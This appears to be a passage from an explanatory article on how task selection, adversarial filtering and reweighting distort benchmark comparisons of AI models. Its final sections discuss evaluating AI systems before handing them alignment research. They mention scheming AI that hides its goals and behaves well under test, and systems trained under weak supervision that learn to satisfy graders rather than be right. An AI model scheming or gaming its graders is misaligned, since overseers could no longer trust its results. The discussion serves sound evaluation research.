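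SIREN and the correction in *SOTA or Luck?* apply only to the overall comparison. SASST adds a search for kinds of task on which the winner does badly.

### What small tests cannot confirm

Splitting a test leaves fewer tasks for each step, and fewer still for any one subset. In the opening example, if A really trails by 30 points on one type of task, ten confirmation tasks of that type give only about a 35% chance of a significant result. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10-point deficit, the company would need about 280 confirmation tasks of that type. If it planned five such claims and applied the Bonferroni correction, it would need about 420 for each.

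Xu and colleagues simulated how often SASST's cautious bound would confirm a true deficit of 10 points:

| Confirmation tasks | Effective sample size | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 40 | 14.5% |
| 200 | 100 | 40.3% |

The first row resembles the most heavily weighted comparison in their study of agents. SASST would almost certainly have missed a 10-point weakness there, so its failure to confirm one does not show that there isn't one. Doubling the number of tasks hardly helps if the rule still puts most of the weight on a few of them.

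JANUS has the same limitation. At the sample sizes used in its three audits, it confirmed a planted difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Reaching 80% required a difference of about 36 points, or 46 for the smallest sample.

A reversal that is not confirmed may therefore still be real, so a company should look at the estimate and its interval as well as the verdict. If the confirmation tasks put A's gap on explanations anywhere from −40 to +10 points, the company still has reason to worry about explanations. The estimate is also a fair best guess, because those tasks did not influence the choice of subset, but only if the company reports it whatever the verdict. If it reports estimates only when they pass a test, they will be too large on average, because chance errors that enlarge an estimate also help it pass.

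After a failed confirmation, the company can't search the confirmation tasks for a better subset and then test that subset on the same tasks. It needs new tasks, but they can all be of the suspicious type. If explanation requests make up 6% of a test, the company would need a confirmation set of about 4,700 tasks to include 280 of them. It could instead collect 280 new explanation requests and use the whole existing test for discovery.

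## Tests built only from tasks that models failed

The searches described so far start from a finished test, but some benchmark builders select tasks by model results while they are building the test. When leading models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores hardly differ, so builders collect new tasks, run one or more models on them and keep only those that the models got wrong. This makes the test harder, but it also changes Q to whatever tasks the filtering models happened to fail.

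### What the filter does to a comparison

Suppose assistants A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use. Both fail the same 100 tasks, and each fails another 100 that the other solves. To make a harder test, a builder keeps only the 200 tasks that A failed. A now scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. If the builder had kept the tasks that B failed instead, the scores would be reversed.

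Model C, an updated version of A, solves 850 of the 1,000 tasks, but 140 of its 150 failures are on tasks that A also failed.

| Assistant | Success on all 1,000 tasks | Success on the 200 tasks A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C (related to A) | 85% | 30% |

C is the best of the three, but it trails B by 20 points on the filtered test because it still makes most of A's mistakes. B also benefits because the builder removed every task that A solved, including half of the tasks that B failed.

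Model A scores exactly zero only if it fails the same tasks every time. If some of its failures were due to chance, it will solve a few of the tasks on a second run. But no reweighting of the 200 tasks can recover the original comparison, because the test leaves out the 800 tasks that A solved.

### The argument over adversarial tests

Two papers from April 2021 set out the main positions. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) present a website where people write examples meant to fool a model and other people check that the examples are valid. They argue that fixed tests quickly become too easy and then hide failures. GLUE, a popular set of language tests, had become too easy for models within a year. Models that scored above 90% on two standard tests of logical inference scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of ANLI, whose examples people had written to fool such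 models. Kiela and colleagues also consider the worst case much more interesting than the average one for systems that will do critical work.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard tests no longer worked. They also accept that harder tests can detect improvements with fewer items. By their estimate, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. But they call collecting tasks that models failed "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

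They object that a model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making different errors from the filter model instead of fewer, as B does in the example. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the filter model's training data. They also object that filtering removes whatever the filter model already does well. If it handles negation well, for example, few sentences with negation will remain, and the test won't show that a new model handles negation badly.

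Bowman adds in a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, that the scores mean little even for a single model. Any person or model that makes occasional mistakes would score 0% on a test made of those mistakes. Bowman still recommends adversarial collection for studying how models behave and for producing training data.

Kiela and colleagues had conceded much of this. They call unnatural mixes of tasks "a real risk" and accept that a test may depend too heavily on the model people were trying to fool. They suggest targeting several different models, and adding naturally collected examples so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. They acknowledge they cannot account for models that don't exist yet.

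The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Dynabench's case for searching out failures is sound, but it does not show that a score on those failures ranks models correctly. Bowman and Dahl propose comparing models through an adversarial contest that measures how hard it is to find valid failures for each one. This is fairer because no model is scored on a test built from another model's mistakes.

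### Experiments on filtered tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how this kind of filtering affects rankings, using 18 language models and four datasets. With each model in turn as the filter, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that these classifiers usually labelled correctly. They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

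Stronger filters produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking also depended on which model was the filter. Some of this was probably noise, because scores on filtered MNLI fell within a narrow range and the six best models were within 1.2 points of one another before filtering. But noise does not explain why nearly every model dropped in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose, when the test was filtered by its own base model.

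The filters also tended to keep examples whose correct label was in doubt. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each example, and they agreed less often on the examples that remained after stronger filtering. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

Results on ANLI were similar. On its second and third rounds, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the test writers had tried to fool, did clearly worse than chance. Phang and colleagues could examine only two such models, so they drew no firm conclusion about tests that people write.

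Benchmark builders now more often select tasks with a panel of models and a voting rule. BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, keeps coding tasks that fewer than half of a panel solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that under such a rule a panel member's own vote can never raise its score, if the same answers are used to select the tasks and to score the models. The vote matters only when the other members' results don't settle whether a task is kept. In those cases, the task stays if the member fails it and is removed if the member solves it.

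Li measured the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from archived results and replacing one member with an outside model.

| Benchmark | Panel size | Penalty for a member's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

These penalties are far smaller than the 50 points in the example, where a single model made every decision, but they can still reorder models with nearly equal scores. When Li scored panel members on a differently worded version of the coding tasks, using answers that had not counted in the vote, the penalty with eight models was 1.24 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, the others in that line also scored 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel.

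Li also examined MMLU-Pro, whose builders removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. On the original questions that remained, 261 of 2,775 pairs of systems changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets. Most of these systems scored close to chance. Among the systems that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

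The clearest reversals appeared when Li added 79 systems descended from the filter models. Chance could not explain 36 of these reversals, and in all 36 the system that fell behind descended from Llama 2. Llama 2 models had held four of the panel's eight votes. However, people reviewed the questions after the vote and removed more of them, so Li cannot attribute these reversals to the panel alone.

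Other builders have checked their own panels and found little effect. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, rescored OpenAI's models on items chosen without OpenAI's panel member, and they did no better. The same check for Google's models changed their scores by less than the sampling noise. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to build security tests, built 40 alternative scenarios with an entirely different set of models. Rankings on the original and alternative scenarios had a correlation above 0.9, although near ties could still have changed order.

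A filter can also raise the scores of the models used to apply it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions that at least two of a panel of five model families had refused to answer. Claude and GPT models, both on the panel, had average safety scores of 8.81 and 8.75, compared with 6.17 for three models from outside it. The paper argues that the filter is unlikely to explain this gap, because the other three panel families did not score much higher than the outside models. But Claude and GPT may have refused more of the candidate questions than the other three did, in which case the filter would have helped them most.

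### Humanity's First Exam

The same questions arise with a much newer test from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 problems that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. One is to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers ran five models four times on each candidate question and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. They then wrote similar versions of each question and applied the same rule with two more models added. They removed ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of four people had solved. This left 136 groups of four similar questions.

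The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be 61%. The measured figure is higher because a model's errors tend to recur on the same few questions.

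The exam is good evidence that the best models still fail some simple tasks, and it helps locate the failures. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. In one group of four questions, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts at one question and only 11 attempts at the other three combined. A developer could compare the four questions to find out what makes that one hard.

The exam can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and Kelly and colleagues state that its questions are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. Suppose a model fails 3% of attempts on the exam. If only one in ten simple questions would have passed the filter, and the model always answers the other nine correctly, its failure rate on all simple questions is 0.3%. The paper reports that 321 original questions passed the first filter but not how many the researchers wrote, so readers can't make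 this correction. Even a corrected figure would cover only simple questions with one reply. Many real requests are longer and harder, so the exam could also make models look more reliable than users find them.

The 73% figure also depends on how the test was built. The builders decided how many questions would involve images, and they kept questions because models had failed them, so image errors may be a much smaller share of the failures that users see.

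The exam also favours people over models. People working without tools correctly answered 80.3% of the 315 original questions that reached the human check, but 90.8% of the 136 that remained in the final exam. Their score rose partly because the researchers removed questions that people found hard. The researchers had also selected the questions partly because models failed them. Even so, the best models scored higher than a typical person.

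Comparisons between the 18 models are more reliable. None of them was on the panel, and 16 were released after the researchers finished collecting questions. But all 18 come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which also made the panel's models, so some may share the panel's weaknesses. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, whose newest models took the top two places. Nothing in the results shows that having only one model on the panel helped OpenAI. Kelly and colleagues also used the tested models' answers to check the questions and to choose which version to drop from each group, so the selection was not completely independent of the models being ranked.

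The panel's own models did much better than A does in the example. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.0%. They did better because a question was kept if any one panel model failed it, and many questions were probably kept because of the weaker models. These scores don't measure how much being on the panel lowered a model's score, since the newer models that scored higher may just be better.

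### When adversarial tasks are useful

Adversarial tasks work best as a diagnostic alongside a random sample of real use, because they provide many examples of failures that might appear only once or twice in the sample. Evaluators should report the two results separately, because performance on known failures can poorly predict ordinary behaviour, as OpenAI found with Challenging Prompts.

Researchers also need an independent test to tell whether progress on adversarial tasks carries over to other tasks. Earlier work had found that training on one round of adversarial examples improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examined whether many rounds would do better, using 1,000 test examples that eight researchers wrote without consulting a model.

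Builders who want to rank models on adversarial tasks should use several filter models from different developers and leave those models out of the ranking. Li's results suggest that a larger panel of filter models reduces the penalty for each member, but not the part of the penalty that comes from related models on the panel. Li also recommends publishing the panel's members, the voting rule and every model's result on every candidate task. Adding models does not fix doubtful labels, which Phang and colleagues found with every filter, so people still have to check the surviving tasks.

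Test builders can also make tasks hard without selecting them by the tested models' errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, looked for tasks that people find easy and treated this as separate from how models perform. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, compared both approaches. One hard set contained 245 items that at least one tested grader had judged wrongly. The other contained 139 items that a language model had made harder by adding flaws to the good answer and true statements to the bad one. Invented facts were the error to detect in 62% of the first set and 28% of the second, so two "hard" sets can test quite different things.

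A builder can also keep some of the tasks the filter solved. In the example, the test could include all 200 tasks that A failed and a random tenth of the 800 it solved. Every task would then have a known chance of being included, and an analyst could correct for the selection with importance weights.

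## Correcting a comparison for the mix of tasks

A company that finds that its test has the wrong mix of tasks may not need a new one. If the test contains some tasks of every type, the company can recalculate the gap as if each type had its real share.

### The weighted estimate

Let dᵢ be A's score minus B's on test task i, and wᵢ the importance weight of that task, P divided by Q. The estimated gap in real use is

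Estimated gap = Σ wᵢ·dᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the weights depend only on task type, this reduces to the earlier formula for the gap in real use, Σ pₖ·dₖ. In the invented example, A is 5.8 points behind by this formula. To calculate it, the company needs only its request counts and the test results for each task type.

Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is right if the test covers every type of real task, the company knows the real shares, and the gap on each type is the same in the test as in use. Knowing the shares is usually the easiest condition to meet. With the earlier count of 200 requests, the uncertainty in the share of explanations moves the estimated gap by only about 1.5 points. But the company must sort the test tasks and the real tasks in the same way, or a difference in labeling will look like a difference in the mix.

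It is harder to know whether tasks of one type are alike in the test and in use. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much error can remain when they are not. It examines a measure of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The score was 50.7% on all problems but about 58% on the problems the model had solved. Weighting the solved problems to match the full set in number of steps lowered the score only to 56.4%, or 55.5% with a more flexible method. Two thirds or more of the error remained because solved and unsolved problems with the same number of steps still differed. This is a severe case, since the selection depended on the model's success.

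### What the weights cost

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few tasks may have to represent a large part of real use. Suppose the company's test has 100 tasks, in the same proportions as the example.

| Type of task | Test tasks | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 55 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Bug fix | 39 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Explaining code | 6 | 9.17 | 55% |

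The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 528, so n_eff is 10,000/528, or about 19. The 100 tasks give no more precision than 19 equally weighted ones because six tasks carry over half the weight. If the difference between the two scores on a task has a standard deviation of 0.6, as in earlier examples, the 95% margin of error grows from about 12 points to 27. The company would estimate that A trails by 5.8 points, plus or minus 27. Even a test of 731 tasks with this mix would have a margin of about 10 points.

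Collecting more explanation tasks helps far more than enlarging the whole test. With weights by type, the formula becomes

n_eff = 1 / Σ (pₖ² / nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of test tasks of type k. Adding 44 explanation tasks, to make 50, raises n_eff from 19 to about 118. To get the same precision from the original source, the company would need about 530 more tasks. The benefit eventually runs out, though. Even with unlimited explanation tasks, n_eff could not exceed about 418, because the test would still have only 94 features and fixes.

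A team building a new test can choose tasks in the right proportions from the start, rather than reshape existing tasks as SWE-TaskFlow does. For *Trace2Eval*, Shi and colleagues labeled 14,603 coding sessions from June and July 2026 using 171 categories, picked 300 candidates with a similar mix, and reduced these to 129 tasks. The last step also favored tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. The share of each task type may therefore match real use, while the gaps between agents within each type may be larger than users would see.

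Capping the largest weights also reduces the noise, but it changes the mix of tasks that the estimate describes. If the company limits every weight to 3, n_eff rises from 19 to 51. But explanations then make up 29% of the weight instead of 55%, and A appears to trail by only 0.4 points.

When grading is the expensive part, cheap signals can help. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few reliable grades with rough scores for every task, for instance from another language model. Their method, LACE, uses the rough scores only to reduce noise, so a biased judge does not bias the result for a type of task. If the reliable grades cover a share π of the tasks, and the rough scores explain a share R² of the variation within a type, precision on that type improves by a factor of

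1 / (1 − (1 − π)·R²)

With 10% of tasks graded and an R² of 0.5, this is about 1.8, equivalent to the company grading 80% more tasks. On eight benchmarks, LACE worked well for estimating one model's accuracy on each type of task. The paper also derives versions for the gap between two models and for scores weighted by real use, but doesn't test either. Rough scores don't help if the test's six explanation tasks are the only ones available.

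A large effective sample size (n_eff) shows only that an estimate has little noise. In the study of written reasoning, the weighted figure of 56.4% had an n_eff of 472 but was almost six points too high.

### Predicting scores on a new code benchmark

Importance weights can be calculated without sorting tasks into types. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's score on a new code benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one, which avoids writing or running tests for the new tasks. Their method, BIS, converts each task description into a list of numbers. It then trains two neural networks, one on each benchmark, to estimate how typical a description is of that benchmark. Each old task's weight is its estimate for the new benchmark divided by its estimate for the old one. BIS caps the largest tenth of the weights, then uses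 the weights to average the old scores.

The researchers tested four CodeLlama models on two collections of tasks, 1,140 from BigCodeBench and 992 from HumanEval and its variants. They used the results on each collection to predict scores on the other. The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution. The error was about 2 points for the share of tasks solved, but they checked this on only one model.

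These measurements are weaker evidence for reweighting than they seem. Linear regression, one of the methods compared with BIS, had an average error of 1.7 points. Its errors in one direction were exactly equal in size and opposite in sign to its errors in the other, which is what would happen if it predicted the old collection's average score. If so, assuming no change would have been off by only 1.7 points on average, and BIS removed about a third of that error.

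The result also depended on the settings, which the researchers chose after comparing errors on these same predictions. With other caps on the weights, some errors reached about 5 points. When they estimated the weights with a simpler statistical model, the average error was around 30 points. With random subsets of 100 tasks, one prediction was off by 17 points. The two collections contain similar kinds of coding work, so the study doesn't show whether BIS could correct for the larger difference between a benchmark and real use. The researchers also didn't test whether BIS predicts which of two models is better.

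### Deployment weights for standard benchmarks

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proposes a similar correction for well-known benchmarks. The paper is mainly an economic model of why AI systems can disappoint users despite good average scores. It compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports, where answers are less reliable in the middle of long spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gives every span equal weight therefore makes the system look too reliable. If the supports are scattered at random, users face twice the average error such a benchmark would measure.

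The factor of two comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. One assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If people mostly ask about common subjects, and systems know those subjects best, a benchmark that weights subjects equally could make a system look worse than users find it.

In an appendix, Gans recommends multiplying the score in each domain by that domain's share of real use, as estimated from usage logs, and adding up the results. The details vary by benchmark:

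- MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, which an evaluator could weight differently for businesses and consumers.
- HELM covers many scenarios, and Gans suggests weighting these by the cost of errors as well as by frequency.
- BIG-bench has 204 deliberately varied tasks, many of them unusual. Its score could count in proportion to the share of unusual requests in real use.
- Chatbot Arena's prompts come from users, but a buyer would still have to reweight them to match its own users.

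All of this is a proposal, since Gans doesn't calculate any reweighted scores. The main obstacle is probably how much benchmark questions differ from real requests in the same domain. A company can count its legal requests, but a model's accuracy on multiple-choice law questions may be a poor predictor of how well it drafts a contract. Weighting tasks by how serious errors would be can also be useful, but the result no longer estimates how often the system succeeds.

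### Testing rare, severe tasks more often

A company may have good reason to test a mix of tasks that differs from real use. Suppose 1,000 of its last 100,000 requests could have led an assistant to delete data. A random sample of 500 would include about five of these, too few for a comparison. The company could instead draw 250 at random from the 1,000 risky requests and 250 from the other 99,000.

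Each risky request then has a one in four chance of selection, so each one selected stands for four requests, while each ordinary one selected stands for 396. A task's weight is the number of requests it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If an assistant destroys data on 25 of the risky tasks and none of the others, its raw failure rate is 5%, but its corrected rate is 25 × 4 / 100,000, or 0.1%. The same weights correct the gap between two assistants.

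The company now has 50 times as many risky tasks as a random sample would give it, but less precision on ordinary work. For the overall success rate, the 500 tasks have an effective sample size of about 255. One destructive failure among the ordinary requests would count as 396 failures, about four times as much as all 25 failures on risky tasks together.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used this kind of correction. Only 11.5% of the add-ons included scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample to have enough to examine. In the sample, 38.7% of add-ons had a flaw. Weighting reduced this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automatic scan found across the full collection. The correction is approximate. It multiplies a weight for scripts by a weight for the add-on's source website, which is exact only if scripts are equally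 common on both sites. It also doesn't adjust for the researchers' oversampling of rare kinds of flaw.

Sampling likely problems more often can save a lot of grading. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use with an error rate below 0.5%. With 500 graded cases, targeted sampling was more than six times as efficient as random sampling. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), researchers tested how well a language model found the few passages about wages in records of conversations with firms. They sorted passages into ten groups by the model's own score, took 60 from each and weighted the results. The variance of recall, the share of relevant passages the model finds, was almost three times smaller than with random sampling.

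The best way to choose tasks depends on the purpose. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of selecting tests for 17 models that classify code. Selecting by a model's uncertainty found failures early, while selecting by how the model represents the code internally gave more dependable estimates of accuracy. Results varied considerably between tasks and models. A company comparing two systems should be wary of choosing tasks by one system's uncertainty. Knowing each task's chance of being selected would keep the estimate unbiased, but the sample might contain few of the tasks on which the other system fails.

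An evaluator can make these corrections only if they know each task's chance of selection. If a safety team picks 250 alarming requests by hand, or collects them from user complaints, nobody can tell whether each represents four real requests or 4,000. Selecting tasks at random within defined groups solves this, as long as every task has some chance of selection.

Even when the odds of sampling each task are known, weighting cannot correct for an important kind of failure that the sample misses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies importance weights to a model's replies instead of to tasks. The researchers alter a model so that it fails more often, then weight each failure by how much more or less likely the original model was to write that reply than the altered one. Weighting cannot recover a failure that the altered model rarely produces,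 and the estimate is unstable if a few failures carry most of the weight. The researchers therefore use it only as a check on another method.

### When the real shares are unknown

If a company can't count its requests, it can report the gap over a range of plausible mixes instead of choosing one. Suppose its developers are confident that features make up 10% to 30% of their requests, fixes 20% to 40% and explanations 35% to 60%. The mix most favourable to A is 30% features, 35% fixes and 35% explanations, where A trails by about 1.6 points. The least favourable is 10%, 30% and 60%, where A trails by 7.4. Because the gap is a weighted sum, its highest and lowest values occur at extreme mixes like these, so the company doesn't have to check the ones in between.

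B is ahead at every mix in the range, so the company can choose B without settling the exact shares. This holds only if the true mix falls within the range, the test measures the gap on each type of task correctly, and B's lead is larger than the margin of error. With the original 100 tasks, the margin of error at the mix most favourable to A is about 19 points, so the company could not yet say that B is better. It would need to test more explanation tasks, because narrowing the range of mixes would not help much.

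If the range includes mixes on both sides of a break-even share, such as the 31% for explanations, the company knows which share it needs to measure. For a published benchmark with many kinds of reader, Gans suggests reporting separate scores for a few standard mixes, such as consumer chat, office work and coding.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, did something similar with actual results. They tested seven open models on four benchmarks, each with three styles of prompt, and found the winning combination of model and prompt style under each of six sets of weights. The table compares the two leading combinations, Gemma-4-26B-A4B answering directly and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B given worked examples first, on 238 questions from each benchmark.

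| Benchmark | Main weight | Larger model | Smaller model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40% | 79.4 | 75.2 | +4.2 |
| MATH, levels 1–3 (competition mathematics) | 30% | 69.3 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 20% | 94.5 | 89.1 | +5.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10% | 61.8 | 71.4 | −9.6 |

With the main weights, the larger model leads by 1.8 points. It also wins when mathematics or science counts for more. Manik and Wang list the smaller model as the winner when TruthfulQA counts for more. They also list it as the winner under equal weights, but that result is a tie, because each model answered 726 of the 952 questions correctly. With up to 500 questions per benchmark, the smaller model led by 0.2 points. If the other three benchmarks keep their relative weights, the smaller model takes the lead when TruthfulQA's weight reaches about 24%.

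Even the 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 before correcting for multiple comparisons). A buyer with a mixed workload may have a better reason to choose between the models based on memory, since the smaller one needs about 15 gigabytes and the larger one 48.

The TruthfulQA gap may not carry over to real use either. The automatic grader could not find an answer in 28% of the larger model's replies and 4% of the smaller model's, and it counted those replies as wrong. The larger model may have lost mainly because of how it formats its answers. A buyer whose software can read those replies might see no gap, and reweighting the tasks would not reveal this.

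## When the real tasks cannot be sampled or checked

Importance weighting requires at least some test results for every kind of real task, and for some work nobody can get those results. For example, an AI company might want its systems to take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The project could run for months, produce more research than people can read and lead to irreversible decisions. Before handing it over, the company would want to know whether its systems do this work at least as well as human researchers.

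Results on work that people can check would not settle this, just as results on features and fixes alone could not show which coding assistant was better overall. The software company could fill that gap by collecting some explanation tasks, but the AI company may not be able to fill the gap left by work that people cannot check.

Some tasks are too dangerous to run as a test. If an AI system trains a more capable successor or tries to change a government's policy, the trial carries the same risks as the real thing. Other situations have not happened yet. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this problem to King Lear's, who had to guess how his daughters would treat him once they had power over him. An evaluator can sample and run other tasks but not grade them, such as deciding how to manage the risks from AI. A random sample of these would have the right mix of tasks,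 but the evaluator would have no reliable scores to average. Extrapolating from easier work is also risky. METR found that none of its test tasks was as messy as writing a research paper.

### Testing AI systems before deferring to them

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, considers an extreme case in which people defer to AI systems by letting them do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working in parallel for months, each perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt thinks a reasonable target is for their abilities and judgement to match those of top human experts.

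The essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with sabotaged training data, attacks that take control of a system, systems that behave differently because they recognise a test, and *scheming*, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals and behaves well in tests to avoid being caught. These are large assumptions. Greenblatt considers scheming a large part of the difficulty, and a competent schemer could pass every test described below.

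One proposal is to test AI systems in a field where people can check the work more easily. String theory might work, because physicists have already researched it extensively. Evaluators could train a model only on data from before certain results, let it continue the research from there, and compare its findings with the physicists'. Greenblatt expects tests like this to be the most thorough, but they would be laborious to set up. Progress in physics would also reveal less about whether a system makes sensible strategic decisions.

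Trial work in alignment research has the right subject, but people can judge only the smaller problems well. Trials also work better for human candidates than for AI systems, because employers know roughly how people vary. They have much less experience with how abilities and habits combine in AI systems, and those combinations may change as developers try new training methods.

A third source of tests is research that was never published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI, have unpublished work that may resemble the research that is hardest to check. If a model has not seen this work, evaluators can test whether it reaches the same findings or improves on them. But the researchers' conclusions may be wrong, and a model that reached a better conclusion could lose marks for it. The supply of unpublished work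 is also limited, and a developer that adjusts its system after each test will gradually use it up.

Greenblatt also wants to measure how well systems behave as tasks get longer and harder to check, and how this depends on the length of their training tasks and the quality of supervision. Researchers could deliberately train some systems with weak supervision, then grade them with much better supervision. If the systems that looked best to the weak graders look much worse to the strong ones, they have probably learned to satisfy their graders. Greenblatt would ideally plot the results on a graph, but doubts they will be clean enough for a precise one and expects developers to rely on their best guess.

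Length may be the easier part of this extrapolation. A one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work. If the systems would have five months to work after deference, the evaluators would have to extrapolate by only a factor of five. But people might need many months, or even years, to check four years of conceptual research.

A few tasks require good strategic judgement but have answers people can check. In forecasting, for example, evaluators can hold back recent data and see whether the system predicts what happened. This works best if the developer has not trained the system on forecasting, because a system with that training may have learned techniques that don't help with other decisions.

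Greenblatt thinks these tests can provide useful evidence for improving a system, but does not expect them to provide high assurance. If a developer had only a few months, the testing would probably be "a huge mess", because it depends on skilled human work that is hard to speed up. In some fields, such as philosophy, extra effort does not reliably make grades more accurate. A developer who keeps adjusting a system to match human judgement may end up with one that reproduces human mistakes.

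### Holding out the least similar kind of task

A developer can hold back some tasks from training and tuning, then test the system on them. Tasks held back at random will resemble the training tasks, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the system handles unfamiliar work. Holding back a whole kind of task makes the test harder.

*The true test dataset for a generalised task* cites a 2018 experiment called SCAN, in which models learned to carry out commands in a small artificial language. The models did very well on commands held back at random, but failed badly when the researchers held back longer commands or new combinations of verbs. A common version of this test holds back each kind of task in turn, and Greenblatt suggests something similar for AI systems that might take over safety work.

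Adversarial selection can make the test more demanding. The developer takes the tasks that people can check, groups them by kind, and holds out the kind least like those used for training and tuning. The developer should judge similarity by task features rather than scores, perhaps by using a classifier or asking a language model to list the differences.

The held-out kind of task should also resemble the work that people can't check. Writing poetry would be unfamiliar to a system trained on coding and mathematics, but success at it would be weak evidence of skill at research strategy. Judging old scientific disputes that later evidence settled might be a better choice, provided the developer can remove the outcomes from the training data.

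Success on the held-out kind of task would show that good performance carried over to at least one unfamiliar kind. The system might still fail on other tasks that differ from its training by the same amount, because tasks can differ in many ways. Testing many tasks of the held-out kind doesn't help much, since they all test the same change from training.

Good results on a few kinds of task establish little about work that can't be checked. Suppose a developer holds out each of six kinds in turn, and the system does acceptably on all of them. If the uncheckable work were a seventh kind drawn at random from the same pool, there would be a one in seven chance that the system did worse on it than on any of the other six. In general, the chance with k kinds is 1/(k + 1). The true chance could be much higher, because the uncheckable work is not a random draw. It is missing from the tests because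 people can't judge it, which may also be why training on human feedback fails to teach it well.

Failure is easier to interpret than success. If the system does badly on an unfamiliar kind of task that people can check, the developer has little reason to trust it on one that people can't check.

A held-out kind of task also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between training methods. *The true test dataset for a generalised task* recommends keeping several different sets in reserve and using them sparingly. Greenblatt considers adding the reserved tasks to the final training run. This might improve the system, but the developer would then have no comparable way to test the result. Greenblatt would first want to know how often small changes in training cause problems.

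### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that evidence from AI systems doing research could be badly misleading even if none of them is scheming. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much more capable one.

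Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Suppose human researchers are right on 70% of tasks and AI researchers on 60%. Suppose also that reviewers accept all the correct work, 20% of the humans' wrong answers, and 60% of the AI systems' wrong answers.

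| Researchers | Truly correct | Wrong but accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 6% | 76% |
| AI | 60% | 24% | 84% |

The AI researchers appear to lead by 8 points although they trail by 10, and a larger sample would not correct this.

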